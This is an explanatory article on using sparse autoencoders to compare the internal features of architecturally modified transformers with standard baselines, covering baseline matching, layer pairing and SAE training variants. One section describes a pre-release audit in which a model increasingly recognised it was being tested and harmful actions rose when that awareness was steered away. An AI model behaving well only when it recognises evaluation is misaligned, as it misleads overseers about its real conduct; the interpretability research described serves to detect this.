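# Comparing the internal features of a modified transformer with a standard baseline using sparse autoencoders

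## What a sparse autoencoder shows about a transformer, and what an audit compares

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents the activity at each moment as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. People can often tell what a direction stands for, such as text in French, a false statement, or a colon after a field name in computer code. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

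Most work with SAEs examines one language model at a time, but researchers can also use them to compare two. Suppose an engineer changes the architecture of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and the modified model does about as well as the original on the usual tests. The two models may still represent their input differently. To check, an auditor can train SAEs on the modified model and on a standard transformer, the baseline, and compare the SAEs' dictionaries.

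### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are common words, word fragments and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers (*d* is usually in the thousands), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then computes probabilities for the next token from the vectors at the top of the stack. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. They change with the input text, whereas the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends.

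A layer has two components. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can take up something from the noun that "it" refers to. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately: it expands the vector into a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and shrinks the list back to length *d*. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. Both components add their output to the vector they received and leave the rest of it standing, which is why Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a standard layer as

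$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the set of vectors after layer $\ell$, and the formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales them. Applying the formula layer by layer gives $h_\ell$ as the original token vectors plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. This running total is called the residual stream. Later layers can use the output of earlier ones only through this stream, and most changes of architecture keep it, so it is a natural place to compare two models.

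### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

We can learn what some of a model's neurons represent by noting what activates each one, but many others respond strongly to several things with no apparent connection. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Barez and colleagues define the term fairly strictly, requiring that the neuron be strongly active for two distinct concepts and that intervening on it change the model's behaviour with respect to both.

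Reading single coordinates is even less promising in the residual stream than in an MLP. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a role in the computation. The residual stream's coordinates have no such role. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and have essentially the same model, so there is little reason to expect any one coordinate to mean anything by itself.

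The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, under which a model encodes many more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that encodes more than *d* features must use directions that overlap slightly, which causes some interference between the features.

A toy case shows why the interference can be tolerable. Put three features into two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

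$$v_1=(1,0),\quad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

A feature's reading is the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, with negative results set to zero. If only the first feature is present, the three products are 1, −½ and −½, so the reading is correct. If the first two are present, the activation is $v_1+v_2=-v_3$ and the products are ½, ½ and −1, so the correct features are read at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors sum to zero and every reading is zero. The packing works as long as few features are present at once. The first coordinate, treated as a neuron, is polysemantic because it is nonzero for all three features.

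Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because polysemanticity can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons, as Barez and colleagues note. SAEs and similar methods can also find interpretable directions where there is no superposition. Training a good SAE on a modified model therefore does not show that the model uses superposition, or that it uses more or less of it than the baseline.

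### Features belong to the model, latents to the SAE

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, we can try to recover that list by training an SAE to learn a dictionary of directions that can rebuild many activations using only a few entries for each. The SAE's encoder assigns a strength to every entry, zero for nearly all of them, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the number of active entries low. In the toy case above, success would mean finding a dictionary of three directions for a two-dimensional space. Real dictionaries are commonly several times larger than *d*, and some have millions of entries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2024) used this method to extract interpretable directions from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

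Each unit of an SAE is a *latent*. It has an encoder direction that detects something and a decoder direction that it adds to the reconstruction. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model itself represents. Most of the literature uses "feature" for both, which does limited harm when only one model is under study but matters more in a comparison. Two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different latents, so someone who counts latents as features would report a difference in the model's features when only the SAEs differ.

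Latents can fail to match features in several ways. A concept may be split across several narrow latents, or a specialised latent may activate in place of a more general one that should have covered the same case. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, concludes that, because of both patterns, an inactive latent cannot be treated as absent information. When a search for a feature fails, the model may lack that feature, but the cause may also be the constraints on the dictionary, the text used to train it, or an encoder that missed what the dictionary could have expressed. Some representations also do not seem to be single directions.

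### What counts as a modification

An architectural modification changes the operations that the layers perform, or how those operations connect. New training text and further training are not architectural changes, though either can alter what a model represents. The modifications most likely to come up are these:

- **Mixture-of-experts layers** replace the single MLP with many, and send each token to only a few of them, as in DeepSeek-V3.
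- **Changed attention** covers variants such as grouped-query attention, used in Llama 3, where several attention heads share part of their machinery to save memory.
- **Looped layers** run the same block of weights several times over, so that depth comes from repetition.
- **A sparse MLP** limits how many neurons or connections can take part for a given input, often with the express aim of making neurons readable.
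- **State space layers** carry a fixed-size summary forward from token to token, where attention would look back at every earlier token.

Replacing all attention with state space layers is the limiting case of modifying a transformer, because the result is no longer a transformer. Researchers can still train an SAE on it if its layers add their outputs to a running vector for each token, as such layers usually do.

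### Three questions for an audit

An audit may set out to answer any of three questions:

1. Does the modified model lack features that the baseline has?
2. Does it have features that the baseline does not?
3. Are its features easier to interpret?

They call for different evidence, and a published comparison that moves freely between them deserves suspicion.

A missing feature is the hardest of these to establish. The modified model may still represent a property even if the auditor finds a latent for it only in the baseline's dictionary, so all the reservations about failed searches apply here. The missing counterpart is a reason to look further, for instance by checking whether one can predict the property from the modified model's activations.

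An auditor who finds a new feature can suppress or amplify it and watch what the model does. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a search for such features across models from different developers, using a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on two models at once. Comparing Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the researchers found a latent, exclusive to Qwen, for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do. The latent appeared in all five runs of the method. A latent for American exceptionalism, exclusive to Llama, appeared in four out of five. Amplifying it changed the model's answers, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

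These are real findings about particular models, but they are very weak evidence about the effects of architecture. The models had different developers and different training data, either of which could easily explain a political slant, and Anthropic states that the method does not determine where such a feature comes from. A single comparison can also produce thousands of candidate features, of which perhaps a small fraction matter. Calling a feature "new" also requires showing that the baseline lacks it, which is difficult.

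Comparing the interpretability of two models doesn't require matching their features. Both models might represent the same properties, but one in a form that is easier for people to understand. An auditor compares how well short descriptions of each model's units predict when those units will be active, on examples the describer has not seen. The result can depend on which units are described, because a sparse MLP could make the model's own neurons much easier to interpret and leave the latents of a residual-stream SAE no clearer than before. Lamsiyah and colleagues also report that, in several tested settings, SAEs scored about as well on randomised models as on trained ones, so a high average score may reflect structure that was there without any learning.

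### Why one similarity score will not do

There are cheaper ways to compare two networks than training dictionaries. A common one is centered kernel alignment (CKA). One runs both models on the same text, collects the activations in two tables *X* and *Y* with one row per token, subtracts the average from each column, and computes, in the simplest version,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

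where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when pairs of tokens that are similar in one model are also similar in the other.

CKA is symmetric in *X* and *Y*, so a low score cannot distinguish features lost from features gained. Nor does a high score rule out a loss. If a baseline's activations vary equally along 100 uncorrelated directions, and a modified model is identical except that it lacks one of them, their CKA is $\sqrt{99/100}$, or about 0.995. With 1,000 directions, it is about 0.9995. A feature that appears on one token in ten thousand will often carry much less than an equal share of the variance, so losing it would change CKA too little to show in a rounded score.

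CKA does not measure interpretability, because rotating either space leaves the score unchanged. If every neuron in a layer stands for exactly one thing, and the layer's activations are rotated until none does, CKA between the original and rotated versions is still exactly 1. Barez and colleagues also warn more generally that recent studies have found results from similarity metrics of this kind to be fragile. CKA may still be worth computing as a quick check, since a very low value is a sign that something is different, although it does not show what the difference is.

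### An audit in practice: Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers have begun to use SAE comparisons when assessing the safety of their products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was published with the model and reports its test results, includes what the company believed to be the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals. Anthropic did the audit partly because, as training went on, the model's output included more and more remarks that it seemed to be in a test. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the results overstate how well it will behave elsewhere.

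Anthropic trained one SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. It then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model on several sets of text, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had changed. On the sets of scenarios designed to elicit misconduct, several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had risen most. One labeled "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of these sets. The same rankings also include latents for word fragments and for colons after field names, so such lists need considerable sifting.

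Anthropic measured only the prompts for one set of invented scenarios, so the model's own remarks about being tested cannot have caused the rise there. Ordinary documents like those used in pretraining showed minimal change. Random chat questions showed large changes, but mostly in latents for conversation formatting.

The researchers also tested the effect of steering the model's activations. On 100 of the invented scenarios, the unaltered model said over 80% of the time that it suspected a test, and it never took the harmful action. Steering away from directions connected with evaluation awareness, some taken from the SAE and some from contrasting pairs of prompts, made such remarks significantly rarer in every case. Some of the directions also raised the rate of harmful actions above zero, to 8–9% at most. Ten random SAE directions at the same strength had a weaker effect on the remarks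 and produced no harmful actions. This is much better evidence than the labels alone, because it shows that changing activations along these directions changes what the model does. Anthropic found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that changed, but it called the experiments "far from airtight" and did not treat the absence as conclusive.

Work of this sort continued in 2026, when Anthropic used SAE latents alongside other interpretability tools in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts its analyses of model internals in the part on how reliable the alignment assessment is.

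The Sonnet 4.5 audit could use a single dictionary because it compared stages in the training of one model. The final model was produced by further training of the early snapshot, so a direction means roughly the same thing in both. The dictionary measures well how known latents grow stronger or weaker, but it is fitted to one snapshot and may have no latent for a feature that exists only in another. A model with a changed architecture has usually been trained from scratch, so its residual stream has its own arbitrary orientation, and a dictionary fitted to the baseline would be of no use on it.

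## Choosing the baseline, the layers and the text

To attribute a difference in features to a change of architecture, an auditor would ideally compare two models that differ only in architecture. This is rarely possible, because changing the architecture usually also changes how many weights the model has, how much compute it needs to run, or how well it predicts text. Any of these could affect what the model represents, so the auditor has to decide which to hold equal.

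### Ways to match a baseline

| Match on | What the two models share | Question it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Average error in predicting held-out text | Do equally good models differ in their features, or in how easy those are to interpret? |
| Total parameters | Number of stored weights | Does the modified model lose features when it has as much storage? |
| Active parameters | Number of weights used on one token | Does extra storage, such as idle experts, bring new features? |
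| Compute | Arithmetic per token, or over the whole of training | Does the modified model gain features at the same cost? |
| Depth | Number of layers a token passes through | Do features appear at the same stage of processing? |

How to match the baseline to the modified model depends on what else could explain the finding. If the modified model seems to lack a feature, the baseline should have no more parameters than the modified model, because extra capacity could explain why only the baseline has the feature. If the modified model seems to have a new feature, the baseline should have at least as many parameters and at least as much compute. For comparisons of interpretability, the models should be matched on loss, since a weaker model might be easier to describe only because it represents less. Some studies use more than one baseline, such as the loss-matched and width-matched baselines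 for the Sparse Transformer.

A baseline that matches a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model in active or total parameters may still differ from it in loss. In *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, Wael (2026) trained a small MoE on simple stories. It has 21.06 million parameters, of which 14.77 million are active on any one token. Wael also trained two dense baselines (ordinary transformers without experts). The MoE's validation loss was 1.579, better than the 1.655 of the baseline with 14.89 million parameters but worse than the 1.561 of the one with 21.06 million. The order was the same for all three seeds. Neither baseline matches the MoE's loss, so some of the differences an auditor found between the MoE and either baseline could come from one model being better.

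Training length also matters. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), MoEs with 10 or 20 million active parameters do worse than dense baselines of equal active size when trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter. They do better when the smaller models train five times as long and the larger ones twenty times as long.

Wael matched the parameter counts by changing the width of the residual stream, which is 256 in the MoE and 320 and 384 in the two baselines. That is reasonable for comparing losses but awkward for SAEs, because a dictionary with the same number of latents is a different multiple of the width in each model. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) is more convenient because its thirteen architectures all have 24 layers and a width of 1,024. The researchers adjusted only the MLPs to bring each model to about 374 million parameters.

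Two models with the same number of parameters can still distribute them differently. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two linear models, which replace attention with a recurrent layer that needs less compute. Each has 12*d*² parameters per block by default, where *d* is the width. One has 4*d*² in the recurrent layer and 8*d*² in the MLP, while the other has 6*d*² in each.

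### The conflict in looped transformers

A looped transformer reuses layers, so it has the compute of a deep model but the parameters of a shallower one. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) holds the effective depth, the number of layers a token passes through counting repeats, at 20. Two layers run once at the start and two run once at the end. The block between them has 8, 4 or 2 layers and runs 2, 4 or 8 times, respectively. Excluding embeddings, these models have about 61%, 41% and 31% of the parameters of a 20-layer baseline of the same width. Their compute per token is within 7% of the baseline's.

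So a baseline that matches the modified model on compute and depth can't also match it on parameters or loss. When each architecture was at its best size for a given compute budget, the four-pass models' loss was 0.05 to 0.08 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) higher than the baseline's. Schwethelm and colleagues estimate that a four-pass model with 410 million parameters performs about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

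An auditor could avoid this problem by training three baselines for the four-pass model, all of width *d*. An ordinary layer in this design has 12*d*² parameters. The looped model stores 98*d*² parameters in eight layers and a small connecting layer.

- **A 20-layer baseline** (240*d*²) matches compute and depth. It suits a search for new features, because it has 2.4 times the looped model's parameters and so had every chance to learn them.
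- **An 8-layer baseline** (96*d*²) matches total parameters. It suits a search for missing features. If it has a feature that the looped model lacks, a shortage of weights is not the reason.
- **A baseline of about 12 layers** should roughly match the loss, and suits a comparison of interpretability.

The figure of 12 comes from a scaling law that Schwethelm and colleagues fitted to 116 training runs, in which a block that runs *r* times counts for $r^{0.46}$ times its parameters. For the four-pass model this gives

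$$N_{\text{eff}} = 48d^2 + 4^{0.46}\times 50d^2 \approx 143d^2,$$

or about 12 ordinary layers, when both models train on the same number of tokens. Most of the runs behind the law had an effective depth of 20, so 12 is only a first guess, to adjust after measuring the loss.

"Compute-matched" also needs a qualifier, because a baseline can match a model's inference compute but not its training compute. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a looped model with two dense baselines. One has the same number of parameters, 1.4 billion, and the other has 3.9 billion, which matches the looped model's inference compute when it runs three passes. But the looped model trains with four passes, so its training compute per token is about 1.4 times that of the larger baseline and 4 times that of the smaller. "Active parameters" is ambiguous too. In *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models*,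 Lee, Biloki and colleagues (2026) count a looped layer's weights again on every pass, so their figure measures compute.

The compute-matched baseline also isn't always the stronger model. In *Loop Before You Leap*, Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model, which runs a 12-layer stack four times, on only 100 million words, repeated until the model had seen a billion. It scored 76.2% on BLiMP, a test of grammar, against 75.2% for an ordinary 12-layer model and 70.8% for a 48-layer model with the same inference compute. The 48-layer model had the lowest training loss of the ordinary models but the worst BLiMP score, which looks like overfitting. An auditor who used it as the only baseline might attribute features to looping when the 48-layer model had merely failed to learn them from so little text.

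A modified model can match its baseline in several ways at once if something else changes. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) describes *LoopMoE*, which matches an ordinary MoE in total parameters, compute per token and the balance between attention and MLPs. Looping reduces the number of stored layers, so the remaining layers must hold more weights to keep the total the same. The comparison therefore tests repetition and larger layers together, and cannot isolate the effect of repetition.

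### A gated-attention design with almost no conflict

Some modifications are small enough to avoid the problem. Gated attention adds a nonlinear step inside the attention component. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention*, trained three versions of one model. With *A* for the attention weights and *V* for the values they combine, the versions compute

$$Y = AV,\qquad Y = A\,\varphi(V),\qquad Y = \varphi(AV),$$

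where $\varphi(z)=\tanh(z+0.001)$ acts on each entry separately. The function has no learned weights, so each version has exactly 153,723,712 parameters. They share every other component, the data order and the training recipe. After about 4.6 billion tokens their average perplexities (the exponential of the loss) were 6.79, 6.76 and 6.77 over two seeds, so their losses differ by less than 0.005 nats. This is close to a match on everything in the table above.

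All three versions have MoE layers in place of ordinary MLPs, so the control isn't a standard dense transformer, and a difference in features would be evidence about gating in an MoE.

Gates more often have their own weights. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore also includes baselines trained with extra attention heads or experts, which add at least about as many parameters as the gates do. This is a sensible precaution when a modification adds capacity.

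The learning rate also needs to be fair to the baseline. *GatedV* (2026) tests another gate that adds no parameters. Halving the peak learning rate shrank the modified model's advantage from 3.66% to 2.40%, because the baseline gained more from the lower rate. If the baseline is badly tuned, an auditor could mistake the effects of poor training for effects of the architecture.

### Training data, data order and tokenizer

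Differences in training text can easily matter more than differences in architecture. Hotta and colleagues also trained models with captioned images in place of half the original text. This lowered BLiMP accuracy by about 3.8 points in both the ordinary 12-layer model and the looped one, whereas looping had raised it by about one point. In an exploratory control, they removed the images but kept the captions and the batching, and the looped model scored 5.7 points below its text-only counterpart. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from the text and how they presented it. If two models were trained on such different data, comparing their features would mostly show the effects of the data.

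Data order matters less, but it is easy to hold fixed when one team trains both models. The strict alignment in *Physics of Language Models* is a good template. Its models share their data, data order, shape, division of parameters, context length, batch size and number of steps. Researchers can also start both models from the same random weights wherever the matrices have the same shape, as in *GatedV*.

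Both models should use the same tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, because most methods compare latents by checking whether they fire on the same tokens. If the tokenizers differ, they may cut a word in different places, and the auditor must then align the pieces before comparing latents. Losses per token also stop being comparable.

Comparisons of public models usually lack several of these controls. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) matches public MoE and dense models on active parameters only "where possible". *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) compares each MoE with dense models close to its active and total parameter counts, from the same family if available. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) compares Mamba-130m, a state space model, with Pythia-70m, a transformer about half its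 size.

Studies of publicly released models, like Anthropic's comparison of Llama and Qwen, can seldom show that a difference comes from the architecture. Often only one training run of each model is public, so an auditor also cannot check whether the difference comes from the random seed. And if the developers have not published their training data, outsiders cannot be sure that a given text is new to both models.

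### Pairing the layers

When two models have different numbers of layers, the usual starting point is to match layers by relative depth, so layer 10 of 20 goes with layer 6 of 12. The best evidence for this comes from Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They ran 2,048 texts through 24 public models and found, for each text at each layer, the ten other texts with the most similar activations. Layers at proportional depths tended to share these neighbours, and the pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion using linear maps trained from a shallower model's residual stream to a deeper one's, which worked best between layers of equal relative depth.

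The rule is approximate. In one of Wolfram and Schein's examples, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share seven of ten neighbours for a text, although they lie 31% and 48% of the way through their models. It is therefore worth computing the similarity of every layer in one model to every layer in the other, and checking that the chosen pairs lie near the ridge of high values. The auditor should do this before looking at any latents, to avoid keeping whichever pair gives the most interesting result.

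The auditor must also choose where in the layer to record activations. The residual stream is the best default, particularly when a feature seems to be missing, because a feature absent from the attention output of layer 10 may already be in the stream if layer 8 wrote it there. Attention and MLP outputs help locate a change. With gated attention, the auditor would compare the attention outputs to see the direct effect and the residual stream to see whether that effect lasts. In an MoE, the combined output of the experts corresponds to the MLP output. Wolfram and Schein recorded only the residual stream at the end of each layer, on the last token of each text, so their result does not show that attention or MLP outputs match by relative depth.

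In a looped model, one stored layer produces different activations on each pass, so a label such as "layer 3 of the block" also needs to include the pass number. The simplest way to match layers with the baseline is to count every application of a layer. In the four-pass model above, layer *j* of the block on pass *t* has effective depth 2 + 4(*t* − 1) + *j*, so the baseline's layer 10 is matched with layer 4 of the block on pass 2.

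That pair needs care because it falls at the end of a pass. Lee and colleagues studied models that loop their whole stack of eight layers twice, and converted the activations at each depth directly into predictions. By the end of the first pass, about 65% of tokens in their looped MoE were already close to the final prediction, against about 30% at the same depth in an ordinary MoE. They attribute this to the same layers ending each pass and producing the final output. The effect may be weaker in Schwethelm and colleagues' design, where separate layers produce the output. But the end of a pass may still resemble a later stage of the baseline than its depth suggests, so an audit should include at least one pair from the middle of a pass.

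An SAE for one pass may not suit another either. In most layers of the looped MoE, between 25% and 53% of tokens went to entirely different experts on the second pass. A feature that seems missing on one pass may be present on the next, so an auditor should check every pass before reporting a loss.

### Choosing the evaluation text

Both models should process the same tokens, in windows that start and end at the same places. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) pairs latents by how closely their activations agree from token to token, which is meaningless if the tokens differ. The text should not appear in the training data of either model or the SAEs, but it should cover the kinds of text the models were trained on, because every latent for code, for example, will look dead if the sample contains no code.

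The auditor should exclude the first token from the main comparison in both models and report it separately. Many transformers direct a large share of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are, a pattern known as the attention sink. The residual vector at the first position is also often far longer than the others. If it were 100 times as long as each of the others in a window of 1,024 tokens, it would account for about 91% of the total squared length and could dominate any measure of reconstruction. Gated attention is supposed to reduce attention sinks, so the first token may be one of the places where the models really differ. The auditor should exclude padding entirely and treat markers for the start or end of a document the same way in both models.

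The sample must also be large enough to catch rare latents. A latent with activation density *p* fires about *Np* times in *N* tokens, and if its firings are independent, the chance of never seeing it is roughly $e^{-Np}$. The comparison of Mamba and Pythia used 10 million tokens. At that size, a latent that fires on one token in a million appears about ten times, which is a small sample for judging a match. Seeing it 100 times would take about 100 million tokens. A latent that fires on one token in ten million has a 37% chance of not appearing in the 10 million tokens. Firings cluster in practice, since a document about an obscure subject mentions it repeatedly, so many short documents are better than a few long ones.

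### The run list

Before training anything, the auditor should write down every model and SAE that the comparison needs. For the four-pass looped transformer, with SAEs on the residual stream at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth, the list could be:

| Model | Layers stored | Layers run | Layers to compare | Model seeds | SAE seeds at each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, four passes | 8 | 20 | 5, 10, 15 | 1, 2, 3 | Three for model seed 1; one each for 2 and 3 |
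| Compute-matched | 20 | 20 | 5, 10, 15 | 1, 2, 3 | The same |
| Parameter-matched | 8 | 8 | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | The same |
| Loss-matched | about 12 | about 12 | 3, 6, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | The same |

This comes to 12 models and 60 SAEs. An audit with only one question needs just the looped model and one baseline, for a total of 6 models and 30 SAEs. In the looped model, layers 5 and 15 are inside a pass, and layer 10 is at the end of one.

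The repeated model seeds provide the seed control, and the repeated SAE seeds show how much the dictionaries vary for the same model. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) matched a five-layer MoE and a dense model on active parameters, trained them on the same data and compared their third-layer outputs. They report no repeat runs, so we cannot tell how many of the differences they found would also appear between two dense models. Three seeds are still not many. Hotta and colleagues used three per model, and the one-point advantage of looping over the ordinary 12-layer model was not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.12).

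The list should also state what a model seed changes. If the looped model and its baseline saw the data in the same order, the seeds should change only the initial weights. Shuffling the data as well would add variation to the control that is absent from the comparison it is meant to check. A similar mismatch arises if the looped model and its baseline share initial weights, because they may then be more alike than two baselines with different seeds.

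## Training the sparse autoencoders and measuring their fit

Every SAE in such a list has the same basic structure. Write *x* for an activation vector of length *d*, *m* for the dictionary size, and σ for the rule that sets most of the encoder's scores to zero. The encoder and decoder then compute

$$p = E(x-b)+c,\qquad z=\sigma(p),\qquad \hat x = Dz+b.$$

Each latent has an encoder direction, which is a row of *E*, and a decoder direction, which is a column of *D*. The entries of *p* are the latents' pre-activations, and those of *z* are their activations. The vector *b* lets the SAE learn a typical activation and represent only departures from it, and *c* shifts the pre-activations. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to bring the reconstruction $\hat x$ close to *x*. The main variants of the SAE differ in σ and in what training penalises.

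### One activation rebuilt by hand

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder directions equal the decoder directions, and *b* and *c* are zero. The pre-activations are then the dot products 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If σ keeps only one latent, it keeps the third, with a value of 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), an exact reconstruction. Without the third direction, the best single latent would be the second, which gives (0, 4) and a squared error of 9, compared with the activation's squared length of 25.

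If all three latents kept their scores, the decoder would return (3, 0) + (0, 4) + (3, 4) = (6, 8), twice the activation, because the third direction overlaps with the other two. So an SAE with overlapping directions needs a way to set latents to zero when their scores are positive only because of the overlap.

### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The ReLU SAE sets negative pre-activations to zero and adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations times a coefficient λ, to the training loss:

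$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i .$$

A larger λ leaves fewer latents active, but one has to train the SAE to find out how many. The penalty also grows with the strength of each activation, which biases the activations downwards. In the example above, the third latent's activation z now minimises $(5-z)^2+\lambda z$, so z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, z is 4.5 and the reconstruction is (2.7, 3.6). *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an activation of 1, which the same penalty reduces to ½. Both activations shrink by λ/2, which is a tenth of the strong one but half of the weak one.

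Researchers call this bias shrinkage, and correcting the strengths afterwards does not fully repair it. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) kept the same latents active on each token in trained SAEs and recomputed their best strengths. The strengths in the ReLU SAEs rose on average, as expected if they had shrunk, but this closed only part of the reconstruction gap between ReLU and the next variant, TopK. The penalty had probably also led to worse directions or a worse choice of latents.

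TopK keeps the *k* largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. It uses no sparsity penalty, which would shrink the activations, and the auditor sets L0 directly. Its bias is that it gives every token the same number of latents, whether the token is a comma or the end of a complicated argument. Gao and colleagues themselves call this "likely suboptimal". If the modified model spreads information across tokens less evenly than the baseline does, TopK may fit it worse for that reason alone.

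Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax the rule by keeping the *nk* largest activations across a batch of *n* tokens. One of their SAEs used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Because all the tokens in a batch draw on the same *nk* activations, those with long activation vectors can use a disproportionate number of them. According to the derivation in *Priors in Time* (2025), the method also implicitly assumes that the number of active latents on each token is an independent draw from one distribution, although neighbouring words in a text are related.

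After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the BatchTopK SAE's batch rule with a single threshold so that its output no longer depends on the batch. The threshold is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. L0 on new text can then differ from *k*, so the auditor should measure it.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and one below it becomes zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains it with a penalty of λ for each active latent, however strongly it fires, so the penalty puts no pressure on activations to shrink. Moving a threshold very slightly usually changes nothing on a given token, so ordinary gradient descent cannot learn the threshold. The paper instead estimates the slope of the *average* loss from pre-activations within a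 narrow window, of width ε, around the threshold. The threshold settles where keeping the latent active on borderline tokens reduces the squared error by λ on average.

Training again determines the number of active latents, L0. Replacing the sparsity penalty with $\lambda(L_0/L_0^{\text{target}}-1)^2$ sets a target for L0, but SAEs can miss it. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which adds noise to the pre-activations, L0 fell as low as 122 against a target of 256. JumpReLU and TopK also tend to produce a few latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. In the JumpReLU experiments, these made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, or fewer than about 79, but 79 such latents would add about 8 or more to L0.

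Evidence on which variant fits best is mixed. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as good as TopK on Gemma 2 9B. Bussmann and colleagues found BatchTopK better than both on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, they found that BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than JumpReLU, but it damaged the model's predictions less only at *k* = 16, the sparsest setting. They also note that earlier evaluations compared JumpReLU SAEs at significantly different values of L0. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, likewise warns that such rankings depend on the training and evaluation protocol.

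For an audit, using the same variant for both models matters more than which variant it is. BatchTopK seems the best default because it keeps the average L0 equal during training without forcing every token to use the same number of features. JumpReLU is also reasonable if the auditor is willing to tune each SAE until its measured L0 matches the others. Public releases have moved to combining methods. For example, the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, described in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), use JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss, which requires nested subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations too.

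### Collecting, shuffling and scaling the activations

The auditor first runs both models on the training text and records the activations at the chosen layers. Recent papers are fairly consistent about which activations they exclude. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) drops the beginning-of-text token and any activation whose norm is more than ten times a reference norm. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also drops padding, and takes its training and validation tokens from different documents.

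When comparing two models, it is safer to discard a token from both if the length filter flags it in either. Otherwise, if a modification such as gated attention removes very long activations, the filter will discard more tokens from the baseline, and the SAEs will train on different text.

Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations, so researchers usually collect activations from many documents in a buffer and draw each batch from it at random. The benefit of this shuffling is uncertain. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a LessWrong post on SAEs for a one-layer model, puts it last of five ingredients and describes its importance as doubtful. BatchTopK provides another reason to shuffle, because the tokens in a batch share a budget of active latents. Both SAEs should receive the same tokens in the same order.

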